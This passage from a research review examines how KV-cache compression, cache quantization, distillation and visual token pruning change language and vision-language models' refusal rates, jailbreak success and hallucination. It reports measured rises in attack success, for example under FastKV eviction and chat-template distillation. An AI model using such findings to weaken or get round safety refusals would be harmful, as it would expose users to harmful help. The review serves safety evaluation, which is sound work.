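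Capability fell much less. On LongBench, a set of 16 tasks with long inputs, the average score fell from 49.2 to 47.6. That would count as differential degradation with a two-point tolerance, but the two tests are not well matched because AdvBench requests are only about a sentence long. Deleting three quarters of a short request probably does more damage than deleting three quarters of a long document, so short harmless requests would be a better control.

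AnchorKV, Ni and Lao's correction, penalizes tokens that look harmful. They averaged the keys at layer 15 over 312 harmful prompts and over harmless paraphrases of them, such as a request for a script that patches security holes instead of exploiting them. The difference between the averages gives a harm direction, much like the refusal direction in earlier work. On new prompts, a harmful one scored higher along this direction than a harmless one 99.6% of the time. The corrected score of token t is

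score_t = a_t − λ · ā · h_t

Here a_t is FastKV's importance score, ā is the average importance, h_t is how far the token exceeds a harm threshold, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If ā = 1, a token with a_t = 1.2 and h_t = 0.2 scores 1.0 at λ = 1 and −0.8 at λ = 10, so a strong penalty will usually remove it.

The table shows the results for the Mistral-NeMo jailbreaks. The first two attack rates are averages over ten seeds. The AnchorKV rates come from a single seed, on which FastKV's rate was 68%.

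| Version | Attack success | LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 29.9% | 49.2 |
| FastKV | 63.2% | 47.6 |
| AnchorKV, λ = 1 | 15% | 47.5 |
| AnchorKV, λ = 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| AnchorKV, λ = 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| AnchorKV, λ = 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

With a penalty of λ = 10, attack success fell from 68% to 13%, and the LongBench score dropped by 1.1 points. Setting λ to 1 made the model nearly as safe and lowered the score by less than 0.2 points. At λ = 300, however, the model was less safe than with plain FastKV. Ni and Lao explain that a penalty this strong deletes so much of the prompt's content that the remaining tokens no longer represent it.

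Ni and Lao argue that FastKV deletes harmful words, leaving the model with too little evidence to refuse. This explanation does not fit well with their correction, AnchorKV, which deletes more of the tokens that look harmful and so should increase attack success. AnchorKV may instead reduce attack success by removing the request itself. Ni and Lao also observed that models sometimes respond to a damaged prompt with standard safety text unrelated to the question. Their judge checks for refusal phrases, so it would count such a reply as a successful defense.

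AnchorKV's published rules also imply that its penalty has no effect when FastKV keeps 25% of tokens. The rules exempt the 30% of tokens with the highest importance, so every token FastKV selects by importance is already exempt. The penalty can only lower the scores of the others, so the same tokens survive at any λ. The AnchorKV results must therefore come from a higher retention rate, a smaller exemption or code that differs from the description.

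The effect of compression may also depend on the attack. Ni and Lao report that, in *RobustKV*, compressing the cache with SnapKV barely changed the success of two other automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN.

### Lost refusals or different wording

The refusal-phrase judge is especially concerning because cache shortening can change how a model declines. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave text-only models 200 harmful requests, each preceded by safety instructions and 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. Each model answered every request both with the full cache and with 30% of it. In most tests, the shortening rule kept the first four tokens and the most recent ones. The researchers scored each reply by keywords and with the HarmBench classifier. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

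| Model and setting | Keywords, full | Keywords, shortened | Classifier, full | Classifier, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.0 | 80.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no system prompt | 99.0 | 79.0 | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SnapKV | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench requests | 91.0 | 86.5 | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit weights | 98.0 | 96.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
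| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 96.0 | 39.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In the main test, on Qwen2.5-3B, refusals detected by keyword matching fell by 17.5 points, but the classifier showed no loss of safety. Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions stayed at 50%. A human annotator reviewed 56 replies that the two methods scored differently and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, in which the model withheld help without using a standard refusal phrase.

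The human check leaves the much larger drop in Llama-3.2-3B unresolved, because the model's shortened run alone produced 122 disagreements and most of them went unchecked. The classifier tests only whether a reply does what the harmful request asked, so incoherent or irrelevant answers also count as refusals. Llama's steady 100% refusal rate therefore shows that it gave no usable help, but doesn't establish that it still declined properly.

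Losing the safety instructions was not the main cause of the drop in keyword refusals. With 2,048 tokens of filler, the shortened cache contained the entire harmful request but almost none of the system prompt, yet keyword refusals fell by a similar amount in tests without a system prompt. Without filler, the rule still deleted about 70% of the prompt, and keyword refusals stayed at 97.0%. Protecting the first 64 tokens instead of 4 raised the keyword refusal rate from 80.5% to 87.5%, but protecting 128 raised it no further.

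The best evidence of a real loss comes from the official HarmBench requests, where the refusal rate measured by the classifier also fell, by nine replies out of 200 (p = 0.035). This evidence is still weak, because it is one of many comparisons in the study.

If FastKV changes wording in the same way, some of the increase that Ni and Lao measured is soft refusals or useless replies. Scoring their replies with the HarmBench classifier would show how much. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also cite two text-only studies of harmful behavior itself. Gupta (2025) reported a "safety tax" from deleting cache entries and reduced it by protecting policy tokens. Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how easily jailbreaks succeed under different compression methods.

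### Rounding the cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights of 11 text-only models at full precision and rounded only their caches. Their main measure is the share of the full-cache model's refusals that turn into compliance, as labeled by the safety classifier WildGuard. This measure ignores compliance that turns into refusal, so even noise that favors neither direction raises it.

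At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench while its perplexity rose by only 3%. This is the study's clearest sign that refusal can degrade more than general capability, although accuracy on ordinary tasks would be a stronger check than perplexity. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.8% at 4 bits, or about four of its 484 refusals. At 3 bits, its perplexity rose to 31.0 but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals, so in this model capability declined before refusal did.

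Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but it was failing at almost everything. At 6 bits, its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold, and the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Many of the responses that replaced its refusals may have been nonsense. Gemma-2-9B was stable down to 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits.

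Xu and colleagues attribute these differences to outlier channels, which are positions in the key and value vectors with unusually large ranges. If all channels share one scale and the largest range is 30, four bits divide that range into 15 steps of size 2. A channel with a range of only 0.5 then usually rounds to a single value and loses its information. With its own scale, it would have steps of about 0.03. If refusal depends on channels with small ranges, finer scales should protect it.

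The repairs mostly fit this account. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut Mistral-7B's losses at 4 bits from 15.2% to 7.3%, and Gemma-2-9B's at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. It barely helped Qwen, but keeping Qwen's first two layers at full precision cut losses from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Qwen had also lost much of its ordinary ability, so that repair probably restored the model generally rather than refusal specifically.

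Storing the cache in 8 bits can still reduce refusals, depending on the number format. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, offers two 8-bit floating-point formats, E5M2 and E4M3. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with E5M2, 7.1% with E4M3, and only 0.2% with simulated evenly spaced 8-bit values. E5M2 is coarser than E4M3, with four values between 1 and 2 instead of eight. These settings matter in practice because, according to Xu and colleagues, cache quantization is now a production default in vLLM and two similar programs.

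### Sparse attention

Sparse attention can also miss a safety instruction, but a later token can still attend to it because it stays in the cache. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small network called an indexer scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one. The model then computes full attention over only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, as *IndexCache* (2026) describes, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token context. If the context has fewer than 2,048 tokens, the model selects all of them, so a short jailbreak prompt would not test the approximation.

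No published study appears to have measured refusal before and after adding sparse attention. *LISA* (2026), which proposes one such method, states that the method changes the attention mechanism "rather than the model's safety properties". *POEM* (2026), which proposes another, warns that the approximation can change outputs in ways that average benchmark scores miss, and advises against high-stakes use without application-specific tests and safeguards.

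DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and DeepSeek-V3.2 make a natural comparison because sparse attention is the only architectural difference between them, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). However, the developers added it through further training that updated the whole model, so any difference in refusal could come from the training. Some newer models have no full-attention version to compare. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, 21 of the 41 global attention layers select entries sparsely and the other 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1.

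### What should carry over to models that read images

No published study appears to have tested refusal or jailbreaks in a vision-language model before and after shortening or rounding its cache, either. Existing multimodal studies measure hallucination and performance on ordinary tasks. For example, *KVCapsule* (2026) reports that five vision-language models performed almost as well with compressed image entries as with the full cache, but its benchmarks do not cover refusal.

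The large differences between models under cache quantization carry over to vision-language models, at least for capability. *HeadGuard* (Banfic, 2026) rounded the image entries in the caches of eight vision-language models and left the text entries at full precision. With simple 3-bit rounding, Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy on six tasks fell from 79.0% to 36.1%, while LLaVA-NeXT's stayed at about 67%. Keys were more sensitive than values in both vision-language and text-only models. Rounding only the image keys ruined Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy, while rounding only the values hardly affected it. In the text-only tests by Xu and colleagues, keys accounted for most of the lost refusals in eight of nine models.

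LLaVA-NeXT would be a good model for a refusal test because the version Banfic used is built on Mistral-7B, and the text-only Mistral-7B lost refusals while its perplexity barely changed. The test would also have to round the cached text entries, because they contain the system prompt and the user's words.

Whether a shortened cache loses the system prompt depends on which entries the rule can delete. A rule that keeps only the first and most recent tokens treats an image like any other filler, and one LLaVA-NeXT image can take up more tokens than the filler in the soft-refusal study. But many multimodal rules delete only image entries at first. LOOK-M preserves the text prompt, according to *Reducing Peak Memory Usage for Modern Multimodal Large Language Model Pipelines* (2026). The method in *Hierarchical Adaptive Eviction for KV Cache Management in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) deletes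 only image entries while the model reads the prompt, though it can delete both image and text entries during the reply. Written safety instructions should therefore stay in the cache under such rules at least until the reply begins.

The text-only results are least informative about harmful requests printed inside an image, as in FigStep. Deleting image entries from the cache could make such a request unreadable, or it could leave enough for the model to act on but not enough for it to recognize the harm. Elluru and colleagues consider text the main trigger for refusal in current vision-language models, which makes the second outcome plausible. *RetentiveKV* (2026) found that some visual tokens attract little attention at first and become important only later in the reply, so attention scores may also be a poor guide to which image entries to keep.

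## Comparisons of distilled models with their teachers

Pruning and quantization alter an existing model, so any change in how often it refuses comes from the alteration. Distillation produces a separate model, usually smaller and with its own training history, so a student that refuses less often than its teacher may have done so before distillation began.

### What the student copies

A developer can train the student on the teacher's probabilities or on its written replies. In the first form, the student q matches the probabilities p that the teacher gives to every possible next token v:

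L_match = Σ_t Σ_v p(v | x, y_<t) · log[p(v | x, y_<t) / q(v | x, y_<t)]

Here x is the prompt and y_<t is the reply up to position t. The second form treats the teacher's reply as the correct answer:

L_reply = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_<t)

Suppose a teacher begins its reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I cannot help") 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. L_match is lowest when the student gives the two words the same probabilities, so the student also learns the teacher's small tendency to comply. If the teacher's one written reply begins with "I", L_reply keeps falling until the student gives "I" a probability of 100%. L_reply needs only the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

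In both forms, the teacher usually writes the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each token. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on vision-language models in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*.

### Why the training prompts matter

Both losses sum errors over the training prompts, so they reward refusal only on prompts the teacher refuses. If every prompt is about recipes or charts, a teacher that refuses to explain bomb-making and one that doesn't will give the student nearly the same targets. Like the compression objectives that ignore refusal, the loss then doesn't preserve it, and a student that already refuses can stop refusing as its weights change. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), a text-only study, also concludes that the composition of the distillation data is critical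 to the student's safety.

However, a teacher's unsafe behavior can pass to a student through harmless replies. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), another text-only study, weakened a teacher's refusal by altering its activations and found that the weakened refusal spread to students through harmless training data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), also text-only, found that unsafe habits spread through filtered data and were 20.0 points more common than in a control trained on data in the same format, although results varied widely between training runs. The student averaged 73.7% on three ordinary tests, the same as the baseline, so a capability check would not have revealed the change. Both studies concern unsafe traits, so they don't show that a safe teacher's refusals would spread the same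 way.

### Training on refusals from o1-mini

Training a student on a teacher's replies to prompts that call for refusal doesn't guarantee a safer student either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three text-only chat models on replies from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 28,190 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The test set, MultiJail, has 3,150 different prompts, also in ten languages. Six of those languages were not in the training data. GPT-4o labeled each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid. The attack success rate, which is the share of replies labeled unsafe, was 3.1% for o1-mini itself.

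The table also shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Student and measure | Original | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, attack success | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, attack success | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, attack success | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
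| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Only Gemma became much less safe, with attack success averaging 19.7% over five training runs. Qwen's smaller rise was also consistent, with an average of 8.6%. Llama's four runs averaged 12.4%, about its original rate, but in three of them the share of safe replies fell from 77% to about 71% because more replies were invalid.

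Most of Qwen's rise in unsafe replies came from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The original Qwen gave invalid replies to 87% of the Swahili prompts, and training made it more fluent. Some of the added unsafe replies may therefore reflect better Swahili rather than a greater tendency to comply.

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that many of o1-mini's replies are "boundary" refusals, which discuss a sensitive subject at length while staying safe. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned the Autobahn and efforts to reduce unemployment while condemning the regime. The trained Gemma began similarly and then listed Hitler's ideas. The other proposed causes are that students amplify the teacher's weaknesses, and that narrow training makes them forget earlier skills, including refusal.

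The repair supports the first cause. A judge model classified 33.1% of o1-mini's replies as boundary refusals, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither. Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training. It also roughly halved the attack success rate on Gemma, though Gemma remained less safe than before training. But this training also excluded the "neither" group, which includes replies that complied with the request, so boundary refusals may not be the only cause of the lost safety. A model trained only on simple refusals might also decline harmless requests, which testing only on harmful prompts can't detect.

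The evidence for forgetting is weaker. All three students got worse at mathematics, but Llama and Qwen did so even when the repair made them safer. A model can therefore lose ordinary skills without becoming less likely to refuse.

Attack success also rose by 0.9 to 8.4 points in three students with 12 to 14 billion weights, so small size doesn't fully explain the results. The study had no control student fine-tuned on the same prompts with refusals from another source, such as human writers, so it's unclear whether the damage came from o1-mini's replies or from fine-tuning in general.

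The choice of teacher may also matter. *EASE* (2025) trains small text-only models on a teacher's written safety reasoning about jailbreak prompts and reports that smaller reasoning models were better teachers than larger ones.

### Harmless data and the chat template

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three text-only chat models, each from a larger model of the same family, on 11,435 harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset. Their loss weighted Dolly's reference answers and the teacher's probabilities equally. As a control for fine-tuning, they also trained the same students on the reference answers alone.

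They also varied the prompt template. A chat template wraps each message in special markers that identify the speaker, while a plain template presents the instruction and response as ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests. Every model used the chat template in these tests.

| Student and test | Original | Fine-tuned, chat | Distilled, chat | Distilled, plain |
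|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

Distillation with the chat template raised attack success in all six rows, even though none of the training prompts was harmful. Fine-tuning without a teacher raised it about as much in four of the six. Distillation was clearly worse only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from further training on harmless chats, not from imitating a teacher.

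The plain template did less harm in every row. Plain distillation generally leaves safety almost unchanged. Llama's 29.8% on HarmBench appears to be an exception, but it may not be reliable, because the rate was about 12.5%, close to the original, with two other versions of the distillation loss.

The students improved on ordinary instructions while becoming less safe. Llama's average score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with the chat template and to 24.8 with the plain template.

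Chat distillation also changed the students' refusal direction. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.53 to 0.75 after chat distillation and at least 0.97 after plain distillation. In earlier text-only work, quantization left this direction almost unchanged.

Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma results don't support their conclusion that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. When only the student used the chat template, attack success on SORRY-Bench was 18.3%, lower than when both models used the plain template (19.2%). It rose to 51.4% only when both used the chat template.

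The teacher may be part of the reason. In its utility results, the study describes the teachers as fine-tuned, and in a separate test, fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter Gemma with the chat template raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. If that model was the teacher, the student may have copied its weakened refusal. But this wouldn't explain why a plain-template teacher appears to prevent the damage that chat fine-tuning causes without a teacher.

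The suggested remedy is to distill with the plain template and deploy with the chat template. It works less well if users can change the template, as anyone who downloads a model's weights can. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the models with the plain template, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0% after plain distillation, and Qwen was less safe after plain distillation (57.7%) than after chat distillation (54.1%).

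### Separating distillation from size and data

The Llama results show why comparing a student only with its teacher is misleading. On SORRY-Bench, the original 8-billion-weight Llama had an attack success rate of 13.3%, and the distilled 3-billion-weight student had 30.9%. Distillation might seem responsible for the whole gap of 17.6 points, but the other versions divide it into three steps:

- The original 3-billion-weight model was already at 26.7%. This accounts for about 13.5 points, which reflect its size and everything else that differed in how Meta trained the two models.
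- Fine-tuning on Dolly without a teacher raised the rate to 28.7%, another 2.0 points.
- Adding the teacher's probabilities raised it to 30.9%, or 2.2 points more.

SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts, so the last two steps could be due to chance. Size can exaggerate an effect of distillation, and later safety training can hide one. To separate the effects of distillation and safety training, researchers would have to test the student before and after that training, or give the control model the same safety training.

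### Students that read images

No published study appears to have compared refusal or resistance to jailbreaks in a distilled vision-language model, its teacher and an undistilled model of the same size. The nearest evidence is second-hand, from *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), which cites 2025 work showing that multimodal models often became easier to jailbreak after learning to reason, either from written reasoning or through reinforcement learning. That result doesn't isolate the effect of a teacher.

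Hallucination has received more attention. *LLaVA-MoD* (Shu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) distilled a model with about seven billion weights into one with 2.2 billion. On Object HalBench, which checks descriptions for objects that aren't in the image, 50.1% of the teacher's replies contained a hallucination, compared with 11.4% of the student's.

Imitation accounted for only part of the improvement, lowering the student's hallucination rate to 39.1%. The rest came from a second stage, in which the student learned from 80,000 examples to favor good replies over bad ones more strongly than the teacher did. Even the 11-point improvement from the imitation stage may not be due to the teacher, since the student also learned from reference answers. Shu and colleagues trained a student of the same size without a teacher, but they compared only the two students' ordinary skills, not their hallucination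 rates.

*Hide to See* (2026) compares its distilled model with an undistilled model of the same size. It distilled Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking into the 2-billion-weight version, using only reasoning that led to correct answers. Plain distillation raised the student's average on seven reasoning tests from 24.1% to 38.3%, while its accuracy on POPE, a hallucination test, barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.7%. POPE's yes-or-no questions may not reveal errors in the long reasoning that the student learned to write. The study also gives no POPE score for the teacher.

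Learning from a teacher with better vision can also make hallucination worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on detailed image descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B. The teacher had an F1 score of 88.9 on POPE, where F1 balances missed objects against false ones. The student's score started at 85.9, fell after training on 2,500 descriptions, and fell further as the number grew to 10,000. The student also hallucinated more in its free descriptions.

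Their explanation is that the teacher describes details the student can't see. If the teacher mentions a mouse beside a laptop and the student can't make it out, the student learns to add plausible objects to its descriptions. In one example, it invented a mirror above a fireplace. The explanation is reasonable, but training only on long descriptions could also make a model worse at yes-or-no questions. Training on equally long descriptions limited to what LLaVA can see would help distinguish between these explanations.

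On-policy distillation can also pass on a teacher's flaws. Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on geometry problems with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that finished only 78% of its own solutions within the length limit. After training on 900 problems, the on-policy student finished 63%, while a student trained on the teacher's correct written solutions finished 76%. When they followed training on written solutions with on-policy training, the completion rate fell to 62%, about the same as the original model's. On-policy training has no equivalent of the filter that removed the teacher's unfinished solutions from the written examples.

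*OPD-Aha* (2026) reports that a multimodal teacher's corrections can collapse when the student's mistaken text comes first. This could matter for refusal because an on-policy teacher would sometimes have to correct a harmful reply that the student has already begun. Earlier text-only work found that chat models often continue a harmful answer once they have begun one, so a teacher might reinforce the student's compliance. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

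Qwen3-VL would also suit the missing refusal experiment, because its developers released both an 8-billion-weight and a 2-billion-weight model. Researchers could compare these models with two newly trained students, one distilled from the larger model and one fine-tuned on the same prompts without a teacher. Repeating the training with some harmful images and requests would show whether the student inherits the teacher's refusal behavior only if its training includes such prompts. Without such a test, it is unclear whether distillation itself weakens refusal in vision-language models.

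## Item-by-item tests of hallucination in compressed models

The evidence on hallucination is stronger than the evidence on refusal, because researchers can score thousands of closed questions without a judge model and check which answers changed after compression.

### Three models at 8 and 4 bits

In the GHOST-Q study of September 2026, Rehman and Shafique compared Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Idefics3, each with about eight billion weights, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The nine versions gave 231,003 answers. On MMStar, the capability test, five of the six quantized versions scored within two percentage points of their 16-bit originals. The sixth, InternVL3 at 4 bits, lost 2.07 points.

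Comparing each quantized version with its full model on six tests gave 36 paired comparisons. Ten were significant under McNemar's test after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Test | Quantized model | Change in accuracy (points) | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Idefics3, 4 bits | −1.24 | 257 | 145 |
| POPE | Qwen3-VL, 4 bits | −0.79 | 149 | 78 |
| POPE | Idefics3, 8 bits | −0.46 | 87 | 46 |
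| AMBER, existence | Qwen3-VL, 4 bits | +1.28 | 14 | 77 |
| AMBER, existence | Idefics3, 4 bits | +1.22 | 67 | 127 |
| AMBER, existence | Qwen3-VL, 8 bits | +0.97 | 4 | 52 |
| AMBER, existence | InternVL3, 4 bits | +0.77 | 27 | 65 |
| AMBER, relations | InternVL3, 4 bits | +1.56 | 20 | 46 |
| AMBER, attributes | Idefics3, 8 bits | −0.63 | 148 | 100 |
| MMStar (capability) | InternVL3, 4 bits | −2.07 | 74 | 43 |

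Of the nine significant changes on the five hallucination tests, five were gains and four were losses. They largely canceled out, so average accuracy across the tests never changed by more than about 0.4 points.

Idefics3 at 4 bits is the clearest example of a loss that would not show up in a capability check. It gained 0.4 points on MMStar, or six questions, but lost 1.24 points on POPE. The POPE loss is unlikely to be chance, and the 8-bit version shows a smaller loss. The MMStar gain could easily be chance. If about 8% of the MMStar answers changed, as they did for InternVL3 at 4 bits, the true effect could range from a loss of one point to a gain of nearly two. Capability may therefore have fallen almost as much as POPE accuracy.

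For a similar reason, the nine-to-one split doesn't show that hallucination is more sensitive to rounding than capability is. Thirty of the 36 comparisons used hallucination tests, and POPE has six times as many questions as MMStar. A loss of 1.24 points on MMStar would be 19 questions, which probably would not have been significant. POPE's size also overstates its precision somewhat, because its 9,000 questions cover only 500 images.

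The results differ more consistently by test than by model. Every significant change on POPE was a loss, and every one on AMBER's existence questions was a gain, even though both ask whether an object is in the image. A shift toward answering "no" could explain this. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so extra "no" answers can lower the score. AMBER's existence questions may be mostly about absent objects, in which case extra "no" answers would raise the score. Visual token pruning does shift answers toward "no", but Rehman and Shafique don't report how often each version answered "no", so this explanation is only a guess for quantization.

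### Descriptions cut off at 256 tokens

Rehman and Shafique also asked every version to describe 1,004 images, with a limit of 256 tokens per description. Most descriptions hit the limit and were cut off. This happened more often with the full model than with the 4-bit model for both Qwen3-VL (79.1% versus 73.1%) and InternVL3 (91.6% versus 84.1%). Idefics3 hit the limit almost every time at every precision. When the full models had a limit of 1,024 tokens, none of 90 descriptions reached it, and the longest was 769 tokens.

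A limit like this hides errors because hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a description. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that models mention fewer real objects and more invented ones as a description goes on. The limit can also bias the comparison. If the full model would write 350 tokens and the compressed model 250, the limit removes the most error-prone part of the full model's description and nothing from the compressed model's. Rehman and Shafique therefore treat the experiment as a check on length and don't report a hallucination rate from it.

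The comparison would still be unfair without the limit, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to make a mistake. CHAIR has the same weakness.

### Better descriptions, worse answers

Gu and colleagues also tested their own pruning method, OOD-VTP, and four ordinary ones on CHAIR, POPE and HallusionBench, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of these four, VTW, removes all visual tokens after a chosen layer. The CHAIR column gives the percentage of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

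| Version | CHAIR | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 23.4 | 84.4 | 59.7 |
| FastV | 22.6 | 78.6 | 53.5 |
| PDrop | 16.9 | 80.1 | 56.5 |
| Average pooling | 20.3 | 82.2 | 59.1 |
| VTW | 14.6 | 65.4 | 43.5 |
| OOD-VTP | 15.4 | 85.0 | 60.5 |

All five methods improved the CHAIR score, but the four ordinary ones lowered accuracy on both sets of questions. VTW had the best CHAIR score and the worst accuracy. HallusionBench uses yes-or-no questions, so an accuracy of 43.5% is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

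The type of image can't fully explain this. HallusionBench includes charts and illusions, but POPE and CHAIR both use everyday photographs from the COCO collection, and VTW still lost 19 points on POPE. A more likely explanation is that the pruned model overlooks objects. If it overlooks a bus, it wrongly answers "no" when asked about the bus on POPE, but leaving the bus out of a description doesn't count as an error on CHAIR.

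Gu and colleagues report neither the length of the descriptions nor the share of real objects they mention, so their results can't confirm this. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* gives these figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images. The full model mentioned an average of 4.4 objects per description, compared with 2.9 when it used FastV and 64 visual tokens. About a quarter of the mentions were wrong in both cases. If every mention had the same chance of being wrong, this drop in the number of objects would lower the share of descriptions with an error by about 15 percentage points. It actually fell by 15.4 points, from 60.6% to 45.2%, so the apparent improvement came almost entirely from mentioning fewer objects.

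Omission sometimes explains only part of the improvement. With 128 tokens, FastV lowered the share of mentions that were wrong from 24.7% to 19.1%. By the same calculation, fewer mentions account for only about half of the improvement in the CHAIR score. The descriptions were also more accurate, but they covered only 63.3% of the objects present, compared with 76.6% for the full model.

The count of named objects also falls when descriptions are vaguer. A model that writes "a busy street" instead of "a bus and two cars" names fewer objects, even if its description is just as long. *AgilePruner* (2026) found the same trade-off in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where relying more on attention to choose tokens lowered both hallucination scores and the share of real objects mentioned.

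CHAIR can rank pruning methods in the opposite order from POPE. Among the methods tested on both with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 128 tokens, FastV had the best CHAIR score and the lowest POPE accuracy. DivPrune and CDPruner, which keep a varied set of tokens, had the worst CHAIR scores and the highest POPE accuracy. *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (2026) reports two kinds of test, HallusionBench and CIDEr, the second of which compares each caption with several written by people. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its method scored better than a rival, V²Drop, on both.

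The gains from OOD-VTP also need careful interpretation because Gu and colleagues chose its settings separately for each test. They dropped 75% of the tokens at layer 6 for the CHAIR result and 25% at layer 18 for the HallusionBench result, so no single pruned model achieved both. The HallusionBench gain appears to be five more correct answers out of 673 questions. On LLaVA-OneVision, OOD-VTP improved the CHAIR score but lowered HallusionBench accuracy from 52.7% to 51.7%.

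Their second CHAIR figure, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, is hard to interpret. It is 0.82% for the full Qwen2.5-VL, yet 23.4% of that model's descriptions contain an error. Both figures can be right only if the average description mentions at least 28 objects, so the second figure probably uses a different denominator from the usual one.

### What happens when the object is missing

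*Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* traces errors on POPE to particular missing tokens. It uses outlines of the objects in the photographs to measure how much of each object survived pruning. With 64 of 576 tokens left, FastV had discarded every token of the object in 31% of the questions about objects that were present. Methods that choose varied tokens or spread them across the image did so in 1% to 7%.

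When pruning removed all of an object's tokens, the model usually denied that the object was there. Across seven selection methods, the full LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 59% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 17% for the pruned versions.

To test whether the missing tokens caused the errors, the researchers replaced up to eight of the tokens that FastV had kept with tokens from the object. Accuracy on the affected questions rose from 5.0% to 64.6%, close to the full model's 68.1%. Using the same number of tokens from elsewhere in the image instead left accuracy almost unchanged, at 5.2%. In the reverse experiment, the researchers removed the object's tokens from a set that had kept some of them, and accuracy fell from 83.3% to 33.1%.

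Tests that use short questions may still understate the problem. According to *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?* (2026), existing pruning methods are reliable on simple visual questions but struggle with complex reasoning, because the relevant part of the image changes as the model writes its answer.

### Confidence and abstention

Overlooking an object matters more when the model stays confident in its answer, as the pruned model did in *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*. In one example, it kept only 3% of the area of a large bus and then denied with 96% confidence that there was a bus. Average confidence on questions about fully removed objects was 82%, compared with 80% for the full model on the same questions. Nothing in the input indicates that tokens are missing, so the pruned model answers as if it had the whole image.

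Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On POPE, the full LLaVA-1.5-7B had a calibration error of 4.0 points. With 64 tokens, FastV raised it to 21.4 points, and 24% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 5.7% for the full model. CDPruner lowered the calibration error to 0.7 points and slightly improved accuracy.

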